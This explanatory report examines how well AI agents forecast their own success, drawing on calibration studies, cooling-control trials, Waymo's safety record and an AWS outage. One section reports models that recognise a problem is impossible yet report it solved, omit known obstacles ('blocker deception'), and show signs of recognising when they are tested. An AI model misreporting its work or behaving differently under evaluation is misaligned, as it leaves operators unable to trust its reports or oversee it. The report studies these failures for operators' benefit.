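Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. Solutions to the tasks change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. Each model attempted the tasks, and other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success, so each model was forecasting the success of another copy of itself.

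The estimating agents worked at different stages of the task. One saw only the task description and the existing code. Another read the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. A third reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code), and a fourth reviewed the same patch with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate. All could read files, but none could run the code or see test results.

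The table gives average estimates, with AUROC, the measure of discrimination, in brackets (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

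After attempting the tasks, the agents overestimated their success rate by 34 to 55 percentage points. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%.

The best (lowest) Brier score in the experiment was 0.26, from the Claude reviewer that looked for bugs. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and one who knew only each model's success rate would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23. On these tasks, an operator would have done better to use each model's success rate than the agents' own estimates.

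The size of the gap depends on how hard the tasks are, so an operator can't correct every agent's estimate by subtracting 40 points. An agent that succeeds on 95% of routine restarts can be overconfident by at most five points on average, but even a gap that small can matter a great deal. If the agent puts its chance of success at 99%, it understates the risk of failure fivefold.

### Why seeing the finished work didn't help

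In all three models, estimates made before the work, when the agent had seen only the task, separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates by a reviewer who had seen the patch. This is surprising because the reviewer had more information.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the agent reviewing it. Before the work starts, an agent has to consider what makes the task difficult, whereas an agent reviewing coherent code afterwards tends to judge whether it looks plausible. In one task, involving a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of the setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. The reviewing agent found the patch's logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

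The evidence for this effect is thin. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the before-and-after differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models show the same pattern, but even if the patch made no difference, the earlier estimate would do better in all three of three independent comparisons one time in eight. These comparisons also weren't fully independent, because the models worked on the same tasks. Gemini's result adds little evidence, since its estimates before the work averaged 99% and so could hardly distinguish one task from another.

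A safer reading is that seeing the patch gave no clear improvement. Reviewers who can run tests may well do better. An agent that has restarted a cloud service can check whether the service responds, which should be more informative than rereading its own commands. But that check wouldn't catch the repairs in Incident-Arena that were working when the agent declared the job done but failed later.

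### Falling confidence during the work

If an agent's confidence fell when a task was going wrong, an operator could stop the run early or call an engineer. In this experiment, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. GPT's fell from 67% to 63% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 80% to 67%.

Confidence fell whether or not the task was going wrong. It declined on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, and the average estimates for successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other. Claude lost a little more confidence on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A rule that stopped every run whose confidence dropped below 30% would probably have ended most of Claude's successful runs along with the failures.

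GPT's estimates became much more accurate on average, but they got no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Its overconfidence shrank from 32 points to 12 between the first and last checkpoints, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Claude ended up ten points underconfident. Gemini was a partial exception to the lack of improvement in discrimination. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but it solved only 22 tasks, and its changes in confidence had no significant relationship with the outcome.

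The question itself may have caused some of the doubt, because the instructions asked the agent to consider whether there were signs of confusion, and half-finished work usually contains some.

### What changed when reviewers looked for bugs

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. The share of failed tasks given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. One patch that failed had added an identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetches from its database. The ordinary reviewer approved of the small, tidy change and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the result, and estimated 25%.

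Telling the reviewer to look for bugs can help in two ways. It may lower all the reviewer's estimates, which improves calibration whenever most tasks fail, or it may lower them mainly for bad patches, which is more useful. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates reduced its expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when it was told to look for bugs. The correction made the estimates accurate on average but no better at identifying bad patches.

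Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results don't establish that the models were detecting bad patches. The bug hunt also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52, which is small compared with the cost of an outage.

Using a different model as reviewer didn't eliminate overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about both their own patches and each other's. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Agreement between models wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. Before starting work, all three models agreed on whether they would succeed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After the bug hunt, they agreed on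 44% of the tasks and were right 38% of the time when they agreed.

The researchers also tried combining the estimates made before and after the work. Taking the higher of the two gave GPT and Claude their best AUROCs (0.68 and 0.65) but also their worst overconfidence. The high AUROCs may be partly luck, because picking the best of six methods on 100 tasks can overstate how good that method is (the optimiser's curse). An operator would need to check it on new tasks.

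### Whether agents learn from their failures

People forecast better when they get quick, clear feedback. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models also do.

Researchers first asked models from three families (Llama, GPT and Claude), without giving them feedback, to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell which tasks they would solve better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception, as the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they would solve.

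The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it solved the task and losing $1 if it didn't. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and told it the result of each attempt. A model that accepted everything would break even on average.

After failing about half the time, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts, and its profit rose, even though it became no better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail.

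Suppose a model can solve 65% of the half of contracts it rates as most likely to succeed and 35% of the rest. If it accepts only the higher-rated half, it earns an average of 30 cents per accepted contract. Its estimates already separate the two halves, but it can't profit from this if they are so high that every contract appears worth accepting.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. The poor decisions came from the estimates. An agent that gains $G$ from a successful action and loses $L$ from a failed one should act only when its probability of success $p$ satisfies

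$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the contract game, the threshold for going ahead is a 50% chance of success. If a successful restart gains one unit and a failed one loses 99, the threshold is 99%. An agent that estimates its chance at 99.5% will go ahead, expecting an average gain of half a unit. If its true chance is 95%, it will lose four units on average, so an overestimate of less than five points is enough to make a sensible rule harmful.

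In the last experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on longer software tasks and re-estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their discrimination improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Discrimination then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

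In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, confidence usually fell during the work. The difference may come from who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the record. The tasks, models and instructions also differed, so an operator can't predict from either experiment whether a particular agent's confidence will rise or fall.

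In the contract game and the short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. This limits the results, as does the lack of a human comparison group. They do cite an earlier experiment, on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did or better. The agents' poor self-forecasts therefore don't show that an engineer would predict their own success more accurately.

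### Newer models and repeated tasks

Companies have since replaced all the models in these two experiments. More capable agents will probably show smaller gaps on the same tasks, if only because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can overestimate its success rate by at most ten percentage points. The mixed trend that Barkan and colleagues found is a reason not to assume that these agents can also tell their failures from their successes. Tests of late-2026 models provide evidence on a related problem, how far an operator can trust one good result.

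Suppose a cloud agent faces 100 kinds of incident. It always handles 90 of them correctly and gets each of the other ten right four times in five. If it tries each kind once, it will average 98 correct, a failure rate of 2%. But the operator can't rely on it for ten of the kinds, or 10%, which is five times the average failure rate.

Both figures are correct. The single-try score is a fair forecast for one attempt at a randomly chosen incident, but an operator who wants to permanently hand over a type of incident to the agent needs to know whether it will handle that type correctly every time, including when the details change slightly.

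*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about land changes seen from satellites. Each model answered 226 questions three times, which showed how much consistency varies between models.

| Model | Average score on one run | Right on all three runs | Wrong on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 77% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% | 22% |
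| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% | 37% |

Opus 5.5 tended to miss the same questions across its three runs. Of the 33 questions it missed at least once, it missed 20 every time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered only about 70% of the questions correctly on all three runs. Rerunning a strong agent and comparing its answers would therefore expose some of its mistakes, but the agent may repeat the others with the same confidence.

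A single test can also mislead a developer who is choosing between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) used pairs of engineering problems, one sound and one with a flaw that a model should reject. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs. A developer who ran the test once could have reported a rejection rate as low as 77% or as high as 97%. Sonnet 5.5 varied much less, rejecting 28, 29 and 28.

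### Obstacles that agents leave out

The engineering study also found that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. Asking the model to think harder about whether it succeeded may not help in that case, because it has already recognized in its working that the problem is impossible and has only left this out of its report.

OpenAI found a similar fault in its own models in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main results from the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, which OpenAI calls "blocker deception".

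Such omissions distort the record that an operator would use to check an agent's forecasts. Suppose an agent attempts 100 jobs and forecasts a 95% chance of success each time. It completes 90, and obstacles block the other ten. If the agent leaves the obstacle out of five of those ten reports and the operator counts those five jobs as done, the record shows 95 successes. The forecasts then look perfectly calibrated, although the agent failed twice as often as it predicted.

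Clear instructions may reduce the omissions. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to state its assumptions, stop and ask when something blocks it, and check with the user before any irreversible or destructive action, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. An operator who uses such prompts would still have to test whether the agent's reports become more complete.

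Instructions work only if the agent follows them, and tests may overstate how well it does. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. One commentator, Mowshowitz, expects such tests to become more misleading over time and interprets similar scores from a newer model as a sign that it has got worse. An operator can rely less on the agent's reports by checking the result directly, for example by having separate software confirm that a restarted service is responding.

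### Forecasts of side effects

Nearly all these tests measure whether the agent completed its task, but operators of critical infrastructure also need to know an action's side effects. For example, a restart may fix a slow service but cut off three others that depend on it. An agent with perfectly calibrated forecasts of task completion would still give that restart a high probability of success, because its forecasts cover only whether the slow service gets fixed.

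Few tests ask an agent to forecast its effects on a physical or shared system. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a partial example, OpenAI's Bio-Probe, in which a model reads about a biology experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model couldn't have read the answers. The model forecasts a physical result that can be checked, but it doesn't carry out the experiment or have to predict unintended damage. With only 21 results, the test could detect a large bias in the forecasts but would provide almost no evidence about rare events.

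A small change to existing tests of cloud agents could provide better evidence. Incident-Arena already checks whether a repair left protected data intact. Before each repair, researchers could ask the agent how likely the repair is to damage that data, slow another service or need reversing within the hour, and score each prediction separately. They would also need to include repairs likely to cause harm. If 99% of repairs had no side effects, an agent that always predicted none would look well calibrated even if it could not recognise dangerous repairs.

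## How deployed agents have performed against expectations

A deployment record covers the weather, traffic and faults an agent actually met, whereas a benchmark covers only tasks that a researcher chose. Two kinds of agent have worked long enough without approval for each action to leave such a record: those that control cooling in data centres and other large buildings, and driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest record with driverless taxis. The companies that built these agents seldom published numerical forecasts, so their calibration can't be scored, but their designs and public statements show roughly what they expected.

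### Google's data centres

In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) described neural networks that learned from a data centre's sensor records to predict its energy use, temperature and pressure. The system recommended settings for the cooling equipment. In a live test, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%.

The published evidence was a graph of one typical day. Energy use dropped when the recommendations were switched on and rose when they were switched off. An on-off test usefully compares a building with itself, but one day can't show how the saving varies with the weather. Critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

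At first, managers at Google's data centres decided whether to follow each cooling recommendation from an algorithm. In August 2018 Google announced that an algorithm now controlled the cooling directly at several data centres, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators had found the recommendations too laborious to carry out and wondered whether direct control could save as much energy.

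Google's direct-control system started with a 12% improvement in efficiency and reached about 30% after nine months. Anyone who expected 40% from the first day would have been overconfident. The figures aren't fully comparable, however, because Google restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings and measured it against the sites' historical efficiency. That baseline is weaker than an on-off test, since it would also count gains from new equipment or a cool year as savings.

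Google gave the system eight safety mechanisms. The agent discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system checked each command again. If the agent broke a limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time.

### Live trials at two commercial sites

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar agent with Trane, a supplier of building controls, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The agent ran the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. Over three months at each site, it used about 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

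The researchers had no identical untreated building for comparison, so they alternated the two controllers daily. Each controller therefore ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the building. They then grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group.

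Grouping the hours by weather matters because weather can easily change power use by far more than the 10% an agent might save. Suppose the old controller uses 100 kilowatts in mild hours and 200 in hot ones, and the agent uses 90 and 180. If three quarters of the agent's hours are mild but only a quarter of the old controller's are, the agent averages 112.5 kilowatts and the old controller averages 175. The agent appears to save 36%, although it saves 10% in either kind of weather.

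Luo and colleagues set 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. Every five minutes the agent generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted the energy use and measurements that would follow from each one. The agent kept an action $a$ only if, for every measurement $c$ with an upper limit $u_c$,

$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u_c$$

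Here $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma_c$ measures how much they disagree, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the agent is. Apart from occasional exploration, the agent then chose the action with the lowest $\mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$, where $E$ is energy use.

The penalty steers the agent away from options on which the networks disagree, which partly protects it against the optimiser's curse. With 100,000 equally good options, the curse could inflate the highest estimate by about 4.4 standard deviations if the errors in the estimates were independent. The penalty doesn't protect against errors that all the networks share.

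In an early version, the networks predicted energy use well while ignoring the agent's actions. They had learned from the records of a rule-based controller that rarely varied its settings, so the weather and the load were enough for a good prediction. A standard accuracy test on those records did not reveal the fault. The researchers found it by changing one action at a time in the model and checking the predicted effect against engineering knowledge, such as the fact that two chillers use more energy than one when little cooling is needed. They corrected it by giving the networks fewer inputs and training them on the agent's own, more varied data, although they had about a tenth as much of it.

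The same fault could affect a grid or cloud agent that learns from years of routine operation. A model can accurately predict how a system will behave under its present operators and still be useless for predicting the effects of an intervention.

Some expectations were too cautious. The building managers had never needed to write out all their limits exactly. Some combinations of these limits left the agent with no permitted action, and others ruled out actions that the old controller took regularly. After the team relaxed these limits, the agent stayed within the 24 limits on measurements about as often as the old controller did, though neither met all of them all the time.

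The team had tuned Trane's controller before the trials, so a typical plant might save more than 9% or 13%. But the saving in a heatwave could be lower than these averages, because the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. The agent saved less in hot hours with a high load, when the equipment ran near capacity and there was little to optimise.

### Later cooling deployments

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that Luo and colleagues ran two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Other companies have since reported savings of a similar size. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that, in a pilot that began in 2021, an agent at one of the company's data centre regions cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% while temperatures stayed within limits.

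*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of 14% to 21% at a large commercial data centre in China. The operator let the agent control four cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The agent ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a safety limit.

Zhan and colleagues estimated the saving by comparing periods in which the servers used similar amounts of power. Comparisons between neighbouring days in May gave savings of 14% to 18%. The highest figures, 20% and 21%, came from comparing runs in late October and November with the old controllers' performance in May. Part of the extra saving may have come from giving the agent more units to control, and part from other changes over those months.

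On a small test installation with a stricter temperature limit, two other learned controllers saved energy but did badly at staying below the limit. One controller's success is therefore weak evidence about learned control in general.

The published savings are also a selective sample. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examined 28 control studies and found that 18 used only simulation, while five were tested on physical hardware or in a working facility. It also cites a review in which savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%, but the baselines differed too much to rank the methods. *Building2Building* (2026) cites a separate review of more than 100 field deployments in buildings, which found inconsistent savings and little reporting of integration costs. A manager who expects savings of 10% to 20% because the best-known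 trials achieved them may be making the same mistake as the academics who forecast the effects of nudges from published trials.

### Waymo's injury record

In the five areas that Waymo analyses, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
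|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

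Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, whereas many human drivers never call the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment can't explain most of the difference. Waymo applies no such adjustment to airbag crashes, which show the same reduction.

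Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the average reduction in injury crashes was 82% at both 170 million and 220 million cumulative miles. These totals overlap, but they would still reveal a sharp decline. If the reduction had been only 70% over the last 100 million miles, the cumulative figure would have fallen to about 78%. Forecasts that the average would hold as the fleet grew were correct.

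Predicting the result for a new city is harder. Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between its five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate varies from 1.95 to 6.71. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate. Applying the same reduction to the human rate in Los Angeles gives a forecast of 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's actual rate there is 0.86. Assuming San Francisco's Waymo rate of 0.67 would have given a closer forecast.

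### Criticisms of the comparison

Waymo publishes its own analysis, although it uses public crash reports and lets others download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that its researchers judged which of the cars' crashes were serious enough that a person would have had to report them to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The 68% and 82% figures cover different crashes and periods, so they don't contradict each other, and both support a large benefit.

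The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which may make Waymo's cars look safer by comparison. Waymo lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers alone. The age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the gap. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

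The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see driving only on pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison.

The analysis counts crashes but not blocked streets, and it excludes freeways. These two omissions matter most for forecasting because Waymo's most prominent failures of the past year involved blocked streets and freeways.

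### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm its choice before moving. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many confirmation requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

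Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its expectation was therefore based on evidence, but from smaller outages and partly from a smaller fleet.

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he recalls that he and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and cars obstructing roads. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee also recommended planning for emergencies. Smith adds that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so an assistant might need to free them in a particular order. If the power cut had also disabled wireless communications, the cars could have received no remote help.

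### Why the requests formed a backlog

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each requests help once every five hours on average, which makes 200 requests an hour. Ten assistants who average two minutes per request can answer 300 an hour. If requests arrive at random and handling times also vary randomly, the average wait is about six seconds.

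Then the power fails, and within ten minutes every car reaches a dark signal and asks for help. If $n$ requests arrive over $T$ minutes, and $c$ assistants take $s$ minutes for each, the number left over is at least

$$B=n-\frac{cT}{s}$$

With 1,000 requests, this gives 1,000 − (10 × 10)/2 = 950. The last car waits more than three hours.

| Situation | Requests | Requests staff can answer in that time | Backlog |
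|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary hours | 1,000 | 1,500 | Almost none |
| Ten minutes, every car asks | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Ten minutes, one car in ten asks | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten minutes, one car in fifty asks | 20 | 50 | Almost none |

The first two rows have the same number of requests. On an ordinary day the requests are spread over five hours because the cars need help for unrelated reasons. During the power cut, every car needs help at the same moment for the same reason. An operator who planned from the average number of requests per car would have no warning of this.

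Doubling the staff to twenty assistants would help little. After ten minutes, 900 requests would still be left, and the last car would wait an hour and a half. Congestion can also slow the assistants down. If each request took four minutes because the cars were boxed in, ten assistants could answer only 150 an hour, and the backlog would keep growing even at the ordinary rate of 200 requests an hour.

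Reducing the number of confirmation requests works better, as the last row of the table shows. Waymo did this after the power cut, with updates that give its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark signals more decisively. This carries a risk, because some of the confirmations may have prevented mistakes.

The national cyber security agencies advise that an uncertain agent should stop and hand over to a person. This works when one agent has one problem. But if a regional fault makes hundreds of cloud agents uncertain at once, each may correctly ask for help and wait while the fault spreads.

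### Freeways, school buses and fixes that did not hold

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, one of the company's engineering directors, said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The company had therefore identified both kinds of situation that later caused trouble.

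In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the software. Its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to freeways in July and that Waymo expanded its California service area in August.

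On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The company says the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures.

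A similar sequence had led to a recall in December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. Some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing, apparently because their software classified them as blocking the bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports 12 citations in under two months. Waymo said a November software update had solved the problem, but Austin's school district reported at least five more violations after the company told it of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

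Releasing a software fix involves predicting how well it will work, and in these two cases the prediction was too optimistic. The two cases don't show that most of Waymo's fixes fail. Federal investigators opened an inquiry in May 2024 after 22 reports of possible traffic violations and other unexpected behaviour, and closed it after Waymo updated its software. Successful fixes also get less news coverage than failed ones.

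### Averages and rare shared conditions

The power cut suggests a pattern in which an agent performs well on average, but its developer fails to foresee how a rare condition will affect the whole fleet. There is some further support from May 2026, when Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. A storm can flood many streets at once, so it can affect many cars together.

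Construction zones and school buses fit the pattern less well, since neither is rare and Waymo knew about both. But as in the power cut, every car was running much the same software, so three cars entering one closed construction area are closer to one failure than to three independent ones. A low failure rate per car is therefore little help in predicting how many will fail together, and the same is true of identical agents at many substations.

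Several results were better than expected. Google's operators were surprised by the savings that direct control achieved, for example by using winter weather to produce colder water. Luo and colleagues found that some of their limits were stricter than necessary, and their agent's savings grew during the trial. During the power cut, Waymo's cars still crossed thousands of dark signals. Developers therefore don't always overestimate their agents, and Waymo's injury record is a reason not to lower every forecast by the same amount.

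The cooling results are weaker evidence about rare conditions. None of these trials reports how a fleet of agents performed during a heatwave or power cut across many sites, and even 2,000 hours without a breach can't rule out an average of one every four weeks. Cooling companies can also choose which results to publish, whereas passers-by can see a taxi blocking a junction.

When its agent's confidence is low, a Google data centre can return to its on-site rules without waiting for anyone, and a hundred sites could do so at once. But a Waymo car that needed confirmation had to wait for one of a limited number of people.

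## Infrastructure failures that followed actions expected to be safe

Performance records show how often an agent fails, but seldom how a failure spreads through a system. Reports on individual failures can fill that gap because investigators reconstruct what each part of the system did, sometimes to the second. Four recent failures followed actions that someone had reason to think were safe. Conventional automation caused a long disruption at AWS in October 2025, and an AI agent may have caused a much smaller one there that December. In the other two cases, the Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the halt to US flights in November 2026, people took the actions.

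### An empty address record at AWS

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records and use software to update them as machines fail and AWS adds capacity.

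A program called the Planner monitored the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, and regularly wrote a new plan of which load balancers each DynamoDB address should lead to. Programs called Enactors applied the plans. AWS ran three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, so that updates could continue if one or two failed. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. After finishing, it deleted any plans much older than the one it had just applied.

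Each rule looks safe by itself. Late on 19 October 2025, in the Northern Virginia region, they combined as follows:

1. One Enactor, call it A, checked its plan and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it to every address.
3. As B started its clean-up, A reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A's check was by then too out of date to prevent this.
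4. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was many generations old.

The deletion left DynamoDB's main address with an empty record, so programs that looked it up found no machine to connect to. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept any Enactor from applying another plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

The design relied on an Enactor finishing soon after its check, which it normally did. AWS had missed the interaction between a slow Enactor, a fast one and the clean-up.

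The extra Enactors protected against breakdowns but also made this race possible. If each of the three Enactors is down 1% of the time and the breakdowns are independent, all three will be down together only a millionth of the time. With a single Enactor, the records would go without updates far more often, but this race couldn't have happened. A reliability forecast based only on breakdowns would include the benefit of the extra Enactors but omit the added risk of a race.

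Engineers restored the records by 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40, less than three hours after the fault began. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, mainly because other services had trouble recovering.

| Service | How the fault reached it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| EC2, which rents out virtual servers | It needs DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines, so it could not start new virtual servers | 1:50 pm |
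| Network load balancers | Health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, then removed working capacity | 2:09 pm |
| Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | Failed health checks shut down some of its machines while EC2 was still struggling to supply new ones | 2:15 pm |

EC2's software holds a lease on each physical machine and has to confirm it every few minutes. The confirmations depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the fault. When DynamoDB recovered, so many machines needed new leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and the software queued more.

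A simplified example shows how such a system gets stuck. Suppose 20,000 machines request a lease at once, the software handles 1,000 requests a minute in order, and a request expires after five minutes. The software grants 5,000 leases in the first five minutes. The other 15,000 requests expire, and the machines send new ones, which queue behind the expired ones. If the software processes the expired requests first, that takes 15 minutes, and the new requests expire in the meantime.

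AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted the software, which emptied its queues. Work that is normally spread out had arrived all at once, as Waymo's confirmation requests did during the San Francisco power cut.

The failures differed slightly from those the company had planned for. Its customer support site moved to another region as designed, and could bypass the account-data system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, which locked out legitimate customers.

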